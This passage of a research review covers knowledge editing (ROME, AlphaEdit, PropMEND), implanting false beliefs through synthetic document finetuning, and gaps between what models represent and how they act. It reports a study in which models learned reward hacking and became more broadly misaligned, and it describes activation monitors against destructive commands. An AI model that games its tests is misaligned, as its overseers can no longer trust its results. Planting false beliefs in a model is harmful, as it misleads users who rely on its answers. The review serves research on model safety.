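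| Method | Facts that should change and did | Facts that should have stayed the same but were lost |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 60.47% | 65.92% |
| MEMIT | 58.17% | 65.85% |
| PMET | 58.93% | 66.28% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.83% | 71.19% |
| GLAME | 68.23% | 54.46% |

AlphaEdit did the most damage, even though it restricts each change to directions that a sample of existing keys does not use. This can protect facts about other subjects, but it cannot separate two facts that share the edited key. Park, Kim and Jo (2025) describe another source of damage in *SUIT*, using the example of an edit that changes Chrome's developer from Google to Apple. The key for "Chrome" also reflects features that many names share, such as being a proper noun, so part of the change spreads to other subjects. Removing the shared part from the key preserved far more unrelated knowledge than AlphaEdit did, without making the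 edits less successful.

Huang and colleagues also found that facts that should have stayed the same were more often lost when their keys were close to the edited key. Facts that should have changed did so most often when their keys were moderately close. Very close keys sometimes made the results worse, because those keys had to produce different answers. We would expect this pattern from the formula for $f$, but it is only a correlation.

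An earlier paper, *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024), proposed comparing facts by their training gradients, which show how the weights would have to change to learn each fact. If the edited fact and a related one have similar gradients, changing one should help change the other. Huang and colleagues found some support for a version of this idea. For most of the methods they tested, a related fact was more likely to change if training tended to move the two facts together. Their own method plans the changes to all related facts at once and rejects edits that look too risky. It improved scores for both spreading changes and preserving facts by at least 7%.

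### PropMEND

Most editing methods are designed to make a model repeat a new fact, including in other words. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, trained an editor to make the consequences follow as well. The editor is a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is a change to another network's weights. It begins with the gradient from an ordinary training step on a sentence such as "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK". It modifies that gradient and applies it to the language model, which then has to answer questions such as "What year was the prime minister of the UK born?" Training adjusts the hypernetwork, over thousands of example edits, to minimise

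$$L = -\frac{c}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log p_{\text{new}}(a_i \mid q_i) \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_{\text{new}}\right)$$

The first term is small when the edited model gives a high probability to the right answer $a_i$ for each of the $P$ follow-up questions $q_i$. The second term grows as the edited model's predictions on an unrelated question move away from the original model's, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. MEND, which PropMEND extends, used rewordings of the original question instead of follow-up questions.

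Liu and colleagues noticed that a model can often answer RippleEdits questions by repeating part of the edit sentence. In 31.9% of the questions in their test set, the answer appeared word for word in that sentence. One such question is "Who is Britain's prime minister?", which a model can answer by repeating "Keir Starmer". The researchers therefore reported separate scores for a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, on questions whose answers did not appear in the edit sentence.

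| | Answer in the edit sentence | Answer not in the edit sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Ordinary training on the new sentence | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEMIT (better of two versions) | 22.5% | 12.7% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |

Ordinary training taught the model to repeat the new fact but not to use it. On questions that needed more than repetition, PropMEND scored nearly twice as high as the next best weight edit and matched the score from putting the fact in the prompt. Some of this gain may reflect better general question answering, because accuracy also rose from 27.7% to 35.4% on questions that the edit should not have affected. The low scores also partly reflect missing knowledge. A model that never learned who Starmer's siblings are cannot name the prime minister's siblings, even if it can use the new fact that Starmer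 is prime minister.

To remove that obstacle, Liu and colleagues wrote a second test about invented people with links to well-known countries and other familiar entities. For example, the model is given the new fact that Adam Jacobson was born in the US, then asked for the currency of the country where he was born. PropMEND scored 64.0% when the hypernetwork had been trained on the same entities and relations, but only 17.7% when both were new to it. It seems to have learned to spread changes along particular relations more than to spread them in general.

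### Synthetic documents and belief depth

Synthetic document finetuning takes a different approach, training a model on thousands of generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared it with prompting and with AlphaEdit, which they call a mechanistic edit because it changes the weights thought to hold a particular association. They implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The claims fell into four groups:

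- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025;
- plausible but false events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022;
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air;
- egregious errors, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

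For each claim, the researchers wrote a description of a world in which it was true, including background and likely consequences. A language model then proposed types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, wrote the documents and revised them. The training set had 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Each synthetic document began with a short tag that the model being trained did not have to predict. Without the tag and the web pages, the trained model tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

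The researchers also put a fair amount of work into the other two methods. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they turned each part of the description into a separate edit.

Slocum and colleagues used three measures of what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one from ordinary training. The first was generality, or whether the model used the claim in tasks without being asked about it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model in separate tests for smart oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their usual temperature.

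To measure robustness, they warned the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find the error in text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they trained a probe on ordinary true and false statements and used it to test whether the model's internal representation of the claim resembled that of a true statement. For a harder test, they implanted 20 true and 20 false claims in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained new probes on all but one of these claims, plus 20 that had not been implanted, and then tested the probes on the one left out.

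| | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in related tasks | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly |
| Survived challenges | Often abandoned | Poorly | Mostly, except for egregious claims |
| Looked true to the ordinary probe | Mostly | Poorly | Mostly, except for egregious claims |
| Escaped the harder probes | No | No | Only the most plausible claims |

The ordinary probe also classed prompted claims as true, though models often abandoned those claims when challenged, so a "true" result is weak evidence of a settled belief. When synthetic documents were used to teach the false claims, the harder probes detected none of the false events from after the training data ended and only two of the five from before. They usually detected the other false claims. Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim, because the probes may have responded to words of surprise,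 which were unusually common in the synthetic documents.

Belief in the claims also stayed about the same when Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing, used up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Belief was at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones.

AlphaEdit may have failed partly because it is designed for a short subject and a short answer, such as "France" and "Rome", while these claims came with detailed stories. If the subject is "the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment", the key at its last token carries information from the whole phrase, and the edit attaches the new fact to that wording. Adding more versions of each edit did not help.

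Variety in the synthetic documents made a large difference. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts had produced them. Varied documents worked about as well as simple paraphrases of one description on direct questions about the claim, but much better on questions about its consequences. Varied biographies had also done much better in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Realism mattered much less. Labelling every document as false in its opening lines weakened belief only in the egregious claims.

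Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were harder to implant. The model trained on inverse cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as wrong when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model assigned to a claim, relative to the true version, predicted much of how well training implanted it, with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most tests. Plausible claims were usually implanted after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while results for egregious ones kept improving with more.

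### What an edit guarantees about conduct

ROME's formula guarantees only that a particular key will produce a particular value in one layer. It does not guarantee what the model will answer, let alone what an agent will do, because later layers still process the value. Synthetic document finetuning lacks even this single-layer guarantee, but there is better evidence that it affects behaviour. Slocum and colleagues implanted a false theory that traders unconsciously favour prices based on Fibonacci numbers, then asked the model to improve a trading algorithm. The model wrote the theory's price levels into the code. The request had hinted at the theory by mentioning that traders' orders cluster at certain percentages, so the model did not have to recall it entirely unprompted.

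It is also hard to tell whether a model holds an implanted belief at all. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that this is much the same problem as finding out what an unedited model believes. The model may be playing a role, or it may hold the belief only in some contexts.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a belief that passed such tests but did not have the intended effect. Earlier research had shown that models trained on flawed coding tasks can learn reward hacking (passing a task's tests without solving the problem) and then become misaligned in unrelated situations. Telling a model during training that hacking is acceptable in these tasks can prevent this wider misalignment. Jose and Stastny asked whether synthetic documents could prevent it too, if the model learned from them beforehand.

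Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then expressed this view in answers to direct questions, in related tasks and in debates. They then trained it by trial and error on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, until it hacked nearly every time. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs that learned to hack without the documents or any instruction scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models that received the instruction during training scored about the same as models that never hacked. The documents apparently made the problem worse, perhaps by strengthening the model's existing link between hacking and bad behaviour. Even before any coding practice, the documents had raised the model's misalignment on one test.

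A second set of documents, which described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, did work as intended. The original model did not make this link. After learning to hack, the model trained on these documents reasoned about moral questions in that way much more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had much effect alone. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association more reliably than override an old one. They tested one model in one training environment, with far less text than developers use to train a model's general character, so larger efforts might succeed where theirs failed.

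On that evidence, a company's new rule about customer records should be easier to implant than the claim that "sudo rm -rf /*" is safe, which contradicts many warnings in the training data. But an agent may abandon even a well-implanted rule because of something it reads while it works. When Slocum and colleagues showed their edited models a web search result that gave the true account, the models' belief in the implanted claim fell sharply. A false search result was about as persuasive to the unedited model. An agent that finds last year's deletion policy in a shared folder might therefore follow it, even if it stated the new one correctly that morning.

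## Information present inside the model but absent from its actions

A model can also act wrongly when it already has the information it needs. Its actions may not reflect information that researchers can read from its activations, or that it has just written down. This difference between what a model represents or reports and what it does is called the knowledge-action gap. Studies have measured it in medical triage, simple games and questions about culture. The hardest part of studying the gap is showing that the model uses the information at all, which probing its activations cannot do alone.

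### Missed emergencies in patient messages

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave language models 400 patient messages and case notes and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Doctors had labelled 144 as hazardous, for reasons such as drug interactions and overdoses, and 256 as benign. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct flagged 65 of the hazards, or 45.1%. The researchers also trained probes on the model's activations for the same cases, and the best probe separated hazardous from benign with an AUROC of 98.2%. They subtracted 45.1 from 98.2 and reported a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

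The two figures measure different things. The 45.1% is the model's sensitivity, the share of hazards it flagged. Sensitivity depends on how readily the model flags messages, and a model that flagged every message would score 100%. It therefore has to be read alongside specificity, the share of benign cases the model left unflagged, which was 84.4%.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hazard gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign case, so guessing gives 50%. It doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. A probe that scored every hazard 0.4 and every benign case 0.2 would have an AUROC of 100%, but it would catch no hazards with an alarm threshold of 0.5.

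A fairer comparison holds the rate of false alarms fixed. The model wrongly flagged 15.6% of the benign cases. AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, and this curve never falls. If the probe catches a share $s$ of the hazards at the model's false-alarm rate, then

$$0.982 \le 0.156\,s + 0.844$$

which makes $s$ at least 0.88. With as many false alarms as the model, the probe would catch at least 88% of the hazards, so a gap of about 43 points survives the fairer comparison.

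Much of that gap comes from the scoring method, which searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor". The model often advised staff to contact the patient's healthcare provider, which counted as a miss. A refined search raised the model's measured sensitivity to 72.9%. If the false-alarm rate stayed about the same, the remaining gap is roughly 15 points.

The probe's score may also be too high. A physician wrote half of the cases for the study, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. Hazards made up 66% of the written cases but 6% of the real ones. A probe that only told the two collections apart would reach an AUROC of about 83% and classify 80% of the cases correctly, while the model's original accuracy works out at 70%. The probe at the earliest layer already reached 96%, before the model had done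 much processing, which suggests that much of the signal came from vocabulary or style.

### Trying to correct the answers from inside

If a model represents a hazard but fails to report it, strengthening that representation might correct the answer. Basu and colleagues tried four ways to do this. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts that researchers can turn up or down.

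The other three methods changed Qwen's activations. For one, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many separate features. Of these features, 3,695 were associated with hazards, and the researchers set the top 20 to the levels typical of hazards the model had caught. The last two methods added a direction, at varying strengths, to the activations in a late layer. This direction was the average activation for caught hazards minus the average for missed ones.

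| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard-related concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Direction at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
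| Direction at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Changing the relevant concepts worked no better than changing random ones. The strongest push along the chosen direction at layer 23 worked best, but it still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. At strength 5, a random direction did more harm than good, so the chosen direction probably carried some relevant information. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at strength 10.

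Even these modest gains may be overstated, because the researchers calculated the direction from the same cases they tested it on. The counts also cover only hazardous cases, so they exclude false alarms, which the push may well have increased.

The autoencoder's complete lack of effect is harder to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But they had trained the autoencoder on only these 400 cases, and it used about 1,455 features for each token, which is far from sparse. A better autoencoder might have found features that have more effect on the output.

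### Separating beliefs, values and moves

A wrong triage answer could come from misreading the case, from caution about raising alarms, or from failing to use what the model had read. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such causes using a task where they could calculate the correct action exactly. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 map drawn in text. At each step it saw the whole map and whether it was carrying the key, reasoned in writing, and then moved left, right, up or down.

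The analysis covered 3,194 decisions from 200 runs. For each decision, the researchers also made the model choose a move immediately, without reasoning, to compare its choices before and after reasoning.

The researchers first estimated what the model represented about its situation, using probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They combined the results into a probability for every possible state of the game, which they call the agent's belief.

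They then estimated which states the agent seemed to prefer, using inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers an agent's values from its choices. It gives each state a number so that the moves the agent actually made tend to lead to states with high numbers. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the value of the state that move $a$ leads to from state $s$. If the agent makes move $a_t$, its expected regret is the value it loses, on average over the belief, compared with the best move in each possible state:

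$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\max_a Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\!\left[Q(s,a_t)\right]$$

This splits exactly into two parts, $\Delta = R + I$:

$$R = \max_a \mathbb{E}\!\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}\!\left[Q(s,a_t)\right] \qquad I = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\max_a Q(s,a)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\!\left[Q(s,a)\right]$$

$R$ is the belief-action gap, the value the agent loses by not making the best single move given the belief. $I$ is the value of better information, how much more the agent could expect to gain if it learned the true state before moving.

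For example, suppose the probes give a 70% chance that the agent is at position A and a 30% chance that it is at B, and only two moves are possible.

| Move | Value if at A | Value if at B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Right | 2 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Whichever is better at each position | 10 | 6 | 8.8 |

If the agent moves right, the belief-action gap is 7.0 − 3.2 = 3.8. The value of better information is 8.8 − 7.0 = 1.8, and the expected regret is their sum, 5.6. Uncertainty about the position accounts for less than a third of the loss, and the rest comes from a move that doesn't fit the agent's belief and values.

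### What changed after reasoning

In the experiment, the belief-action gap fell by about 43% after the model had reasoned.

| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of better information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

The gap also fell, from 0.316 to 0.199, on the 762 decisions in states that were not in the probes' training data. Total regret fell much less because the probes were less accurate about the agent's situation after reasoning. On unfamiliar states, their accuracy dropped from 100% to about 89% for both the key and the door. Their accuracy for the exact position dropped from 34.8% to 13.1%, compared with about 2.6% for guessing. Their top prediction was within one cell of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards.

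A clearer internal representation of the map therefore doesn't seem to explain why the model's moves became more consistent. However, the probes read only the last three tokens before the move. By the end of the reasoning, those tokens may reflect the chosen move more than the position, and attention can still retrieve the position from the map in the prompt.

The size of the fall is uncertain because it depends on the inferred values. Those values predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves in unfamiliar states before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so part of the fall could come from differences in the fitted values rather than in the model's choices. And because the values are inferred from the agent's own behaviour, the gap measures inconsistency rather than error,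 so an agent that consistently headed for the wrong place could have a small gap.

In three cases where the agent walked into a wall, the model correctly answered in a separate prompt that the way was blocked. The researchers also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned, along with its answers to six questions about its surroundings, the key and the door. In the decisions where they asked these questions, the preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the answers became right or wrong at the same time in only 14 cases. In 66 of the 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, all six answers were correct before and after. Most changes in the preferred move, for better or worse, did not come from the model correcting or losing a fact about its immediate surroundings.

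### Working out the best action and choosing another

Sometimes the neglected information is in the model's own writing, and no probe is needed to find it. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested models on bandit problems, which are named after slot machines. The model faces several buttons with unknown average payouts and tries to collect as much reward as possible in 50 presses. It has to balance pressing the best button found so far against trying others that may be better. A standard method, called UCB, gives each button a score and presses the one with the highest:

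$$\text{score} = \bar{r} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the button's average reward so far, $n$ is the number of times the model has pressed it, and $t$ is the total number of presses. The second term is larger for buttons the model has rarely pressed, and the score is infinite for a button it has never pressed.

The researchers asked Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from 2024, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. In one example, the model had pressed only blue and green in its first 11 turns. The formula gives both buttons a score of about 1.6, with green slightly ahead, and every untried button an infinite score, so the method calls for an untried button. The greedy choice would be green, the best of the buttons already tried.

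Gemma's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet in 58% of all its actions, the model calculated correctly and then made the greedy choice, while in only about 21% it calculated correctly and made the best choice. Among actions that followed a correct calculation, 64% were greedy. Schmied and colleagues tried several stronger prompts, including one stating that buttons with infinite scores are always better, but the results were similar.

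The problem seems to be mainly that the model tries too few buttons. With ten buttons and written reasoning, Gemma 2 27B tried only 65% of them on average. When the researchers had it press every button once at the start, it performed almost as well as the UCB method. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models also stopped trying new buttons early. However, the researchers measured the gap between calculation and action only in Gemma 2 27B, because the smaller Gemma models struggled with the calculations.

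They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that it chooses higher-reward actions more often. The models wrote their reasoning, acted and learned from the payouts. The training increased the share of buttons that the 2-billion-parameter Gemma tried by 12 percentage points and improved its overall results. It also made the model less likely to copy whichever action appeared most often in the prompt. When that action appeared up to ten times, the share of such choices fell from 70% to 35%, but the share stayed high when the action appeared many more times.

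Training also improved the small model's play at tic-tac-toe. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as −1, its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75. Against a strong search program, it went from losing almost every game to an average of zero. These results depended on listing the legal moves in the prompt. Without that list, the average against the random opponent was only 0.45.

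Written reasoning also mattered, since a model trained to act without it barely matched an untrained model that used it. Rewarding the model for pressing untried buttons directly addressed its greedy habit, raising the share of buttons it tried from 50% to 70%.

The paper concludes that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing. The evidence for this is indirect, because the paper reports gains from training only for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models but measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter one. It shows that training makes small models explore more and choose better, but does not test whether training makes a model follow its own correct calculation.

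### Whether instruction tuning creates the gap

Most of the models above had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training rewards caution and even-handedness, so it could have taught them to withhold stored knowledge. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (Floro and Benedetto, 2026) compared four models before and after instruction tuning.

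One of the study's questions describes a festival that needs a speaker on Feng Shui and offers a choice between a Chinese person, an equally experienced Caucasian American, and "either". The underlying benchmark counts the Chinese person as the right answer. A second version drops the festival, asks which identity is most associated with Feng Shui, and replaces "either" with "neither". The table shows how often each model picked the associated identity.

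| Model | Before tuning: asked directly | Before tuning: in a decision | After tuning: asked directly | After tuning: in a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 25% | 85% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 59% | 89% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 44% | 84% | 61% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 94% | 48% | 93% | 71% |

All four models had a gap of at least 32 percentage points before instruction tuning, so tuning doesn't seem to be the original cause. Tuning roughly doubled the gap in Gemma, halved it in Nemo, narrowed it in Llama and left it almost unchanged in Mistral 7B.

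However, the evidence from the untuned models is rather weak. Replacing the associated identity with an unrelated one shifted the log-odds of choosing a person over "either" by an average of only 0.04 to 0.19, compared with 0.91 to 3.45 after tuning. The direct questions may also overstate the models' knowledge. When neither identity was connected to the item, the models correctly answered "neither" only 26% to 73% of the time, so some of their other correct answers may come from a tendency to pick someone.

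Answering "either" may not be a failure. A model can store the fact that Feng Shui is Chinese and still treat two equally experienced speakers alike, and many people would call that the fairer decision. Floro and Benedetto leave this question open and study the difference between the two answers without assuming that the benchmark is right. A gap in this test shows only that an association influenced a decision less than it influenced the answer to a direct question, not that the model failed to use knowledge it should have used.

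### Readable information that a model may not use

Activations retain much of what is in the prompt, whether or not it affects the output. The map in the grid world shows the agent's position, so a probe that recovers the position may show only that the model has encoded the map, not that it uses the position to choose a move. If it doesn't, describing the model as knowing the right action but failing to take it is misleading, because the probe found a connection that the model never learned to make. Okcu and colleagues accept this point and say that their probes show only which information is available.

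In a separate test, they used the same activations to fit one value model to the agent's own moves and another to the best possible moves. The first correctly predicted 45.4% of the agent's moves, and the second correctly predicted 96.0% of the best moves. The second value model learned from correct answers supplied by a planning program, so it may have worked out the best move from information about the map, even where the agent's model did not know that move. The agent's moves were also partly random, which makes them harder to predict.

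A better test is to change the information and check whether the action changes with it. Okcu and colleagues ran this test on the reasoning text and on the activations at its last 12 tokens.

| Change | Switched to the intended move | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Add a sentence saying that the second-choice move is correct | 62.5% to 100%, depending on how settled the choice was | A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases |
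| Add a direction associated with the intended move | 3.6% | A random direction gave 3.6% |
| Swap in a small part of another decision's activations | 0% | – |
| Swap in all the activations at those 12 tokens | 20.8% | – |

Larger changes to the written reasoning also influenced the model's move. When the researchers paired one map with the reasoning from a different decision, the model gave that decision's move a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move that suited the map only 13% to 17%.

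These results don't settle whether the model uses information about its position. The added sentence named a move, so it worked more like an instruction than a corrected belief. The researchers edited activations at a site where a readout could predict how settled the choice was, but not the agent's position. The edits may have failed because they targeted the wrong place, or because the model holds the same information elsewhere too.

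In a more specific test, Floro and Benedetto identified two or three attention heads in each model that seemed to link an identity to a cultural item, and blocked only the attention from the identity's words to the item's. This weakened the effect of the associated identity on decisions by 9% to 23% in all eight models. Blocking the same heads for the unrelated identity did not reduce the effect. In the four tuned models, blocking the chosen heads had a larger effect than blocking any of 400 random selections of heads from the same layers.

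This is good evidence that the models use the association to some extent when they decide. The researchers chose the heads because their attention differed between prompts with and without the associated identity. That criterion is close to the effect the researchers then tested, but the controls make chance an unlikely explanation. Blocking the link also affected answers to direct questions, so the heads don't form a separate switch between knowing and acting. Strengthening the link two- or three-fold raised the share of expected answers by only 1 to 3 percentage points, so most of the gap must have other causes.

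The objection largely doesn't apply to the bandit experiment, because Gemma had written out the right scores before it acted. This makes the experiment the clearest example here of a model failing to act on information it had, although the model is older and the task is unusual. Separate tests are needed to show whether agents also recognise a danger and go ahead anyway.

A monitor can use information in a model's activations even when the model doesn't act on it. For example, it could stop an agent from running "sudo rm -rf /*" by detecting the danger in the activations. Basu and colleagues suggest using their probe in a similar way, to send likely errors to a human reviewer. Before a command monitor is used, it should be tested on whether it can tell destructive commands from harmless ones written in the same style.

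## Recalling a fact in writing before using it

When a model stores a fact but fails to use it, the simplest remedy is to have it write the fact down first. Whatever the model writes becomes part of the input to every later forward pass, so after recalling the fact once, the model no longer has to retrieve it from its weights. This almost completely fixes some of the failures described so far but barely helps with others.

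### One question in two steps

Suppose a model has to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". If it must answer immediately, it may identify the performer as John Lennon so late in the forward pass that the remaining layers don't hold the fact about his marriage.

Suppose the model writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon" before it answers. Recalling the name takes one ordinary lookup. On the next pass, the model reads the name at the first layer and looks up his wife as it would for any question about Lennon. Both lookups use the same layers, so the model needs only one copy of each fact. The written name is also the kind of input the lower layers were trained on, unlike the activation that represents Lennon in the middle layers. The model can follow a longer chain of facts by writing more sentences, without needing more layers.

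Writing the facts down first can improve accuracy a lot. The models in *ImplicitHop* answered every two-fact question correctly when the facts were in the prompt, but at most 64% when they had to recall them from memory. However, if a model writes down a wrong name, later passes use it just as they would a right one. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found that models were more likely to give a false final answer when they had invented facts along the way. Favouring attempts whose written facts were all true improved accuracy.

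Writing helps even with questions that need only one fact and can't be broken into steps. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not state directly. They recovered only 5% to 15% of the facts they had not stored, so most of the gain seems to come from better recall rather than from working the answer out. Writing down related facts probably makes the missing one easier to retrieve, and the extra tokens probably let the network do more computation, as filler text does.

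Models do not always write out what they know when doing so would help. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia questions and found that they recalled more when the prompt told them to think step by step. They did not need this instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning on trivia questions made them better at retrieving stored knowledge.

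### Facts that a model can state but not compare

Allen-Zhu and Li tested how well a model can use a stored fact that it has not yet written down. They took models that had learned invented biographies well enough to state nearly every birth date and 98% of university majors. They then finetuned the models on questions about some of the people and tested them on others.

One question was whether a person was born in an even month, and another was whether one person's birth month came later in the year than someone else's. For the remaining questions, Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, which the models had to learn from the examples. In some runs, half of the training answers began with the stored fact as a hint, such as "October" before "Yes". The table gives accuracy after training on 50,000 people.

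| Question | Guessing | Trained without hints | Trained with hints, answering at once | Trained with hints, writing the hint first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Born in a later month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Luckier major? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 55.0% | 99.6% |
| Difference in luckiness | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 98.4% |

The model in the first row scored well, but it needed training data on 50,000 people to learn a rule about twelve months. With 10,000 people, it scored 75.9% when trained without hints. On the majors task, a larger model was still close to guessing after 2.5 million training examples. Training with hints did little to improve answers given without hints. The models learned to compare majors that were written out, but this skill did not carry over to majors they had to recall silently.

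Once a model writes the hint, nearly all of its remaining errors come from recall. In the even-month test with 10,000 people, the model wrote the right month 91.0% of the time. If it always answered correctly after a right hint and guessed after a wrong one, its accuracy would be

$$0.910 + 0.090 \times 0.5 = 0.955$$

and the measured figure was 94.2%.

The cause is probably the same as for failed two-hop questions, since the upper layers have mostly learned to output the month and not to work with it. Some of the models also often failed to give a birth year alone, even though they could give the full date, because the biographies always put the month and day before the year.

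The 2023 version of GPT-4 had the same weakness. It could state the birth dates of the celebrities in one test 99% of the time, but when asked which of two was born first, it was right only 71.1% of the time for people born between 1900 and 1950. For those born between 1900 and 1910, its accuracy was 52.3%, close to guessing. Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that larger models would not overcome this. Their suspicion has not held up for frontier models, since by January 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could add two recalled numbers without writing either down.

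Inverse search, in which a model has to name a person from facts about them, is harder. Accuracy stayed near zero even when the question listed all six attributes and asked only for a first name, regardless of wording, training method or model size. Writing out intermediate steps offers no obvious solution, because the model must be able to recall each step from the text so far, and the biographies had trained it only to recall facts from names.

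Training text sometimes gives a model an indirect way to recall a fact. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. But it could find the previous verse in the Bible by writing the number of the verse it had been given, subtracting one, and recalling the verse with that number. This works because texts on the internet print verse numbers both before and after the verses. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents so that models can use the same method. Indirect recall may also explain why written reasoning helped GPT-5 with reversed questions, since those were about real facts that appear in many texts.

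### Putting the fact in the prompt

If a written fact helps because later passes can read it, a fact that someone else puts in the prompt should help too. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared putting information in a model's prompt with finetuning the model on it. The experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash and the invented celebrities from the first reversal-curse experiments. With the whole training set in its prompt, the model matched descriptions to names almost perfectly, including in the direction that the sentences did not state. When finetuned instead, it scored near zero because it always chose names it had been trained to produce.

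To improve finetuning, the weaker method, the researchers then had a model read the documents in its prompt and write out what followed from them. They added these inferences to the finetuning data, and accuracy on the reversed questions rose to about the level reached with all the documents in the prompt.

The advantage was smaller on a richer set of facts about 110 categories of animals and objects with nonsense names. With finetuning alone, the model answered some reversed questions about these categories correctly, apparently because other facts pointed to the same answer. When the documents gave only one fact about a category and the model had to work out everything that followed from it, having the documents in the prompt barely helped. These experiments used a single model, which is now two generations old.

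In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) describe the wider pattern with a term from animal psychology. Rats that explored a maze when neither hungry nor thirsty went straight to the food or water once they needed it, so they had learned something that no task required at the time. On this view, language models store such information but use it only when the current task explicitly calls for it or is closely associated with it.

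Their clearest test used codebooks, each of which replaces 40 symbols with others. Small models trained from scratch read the full definition of every codebook and practised encoding messages. For some codebooks, the practice messages left out certain symbols. The models could recite the definitions and could encode the missing symbols with the definition in front of them, but they almost always failed without it. Similarly, a model that can define a safety rule but has never practised applying it may fail to apply it unless the rule is in front of it.

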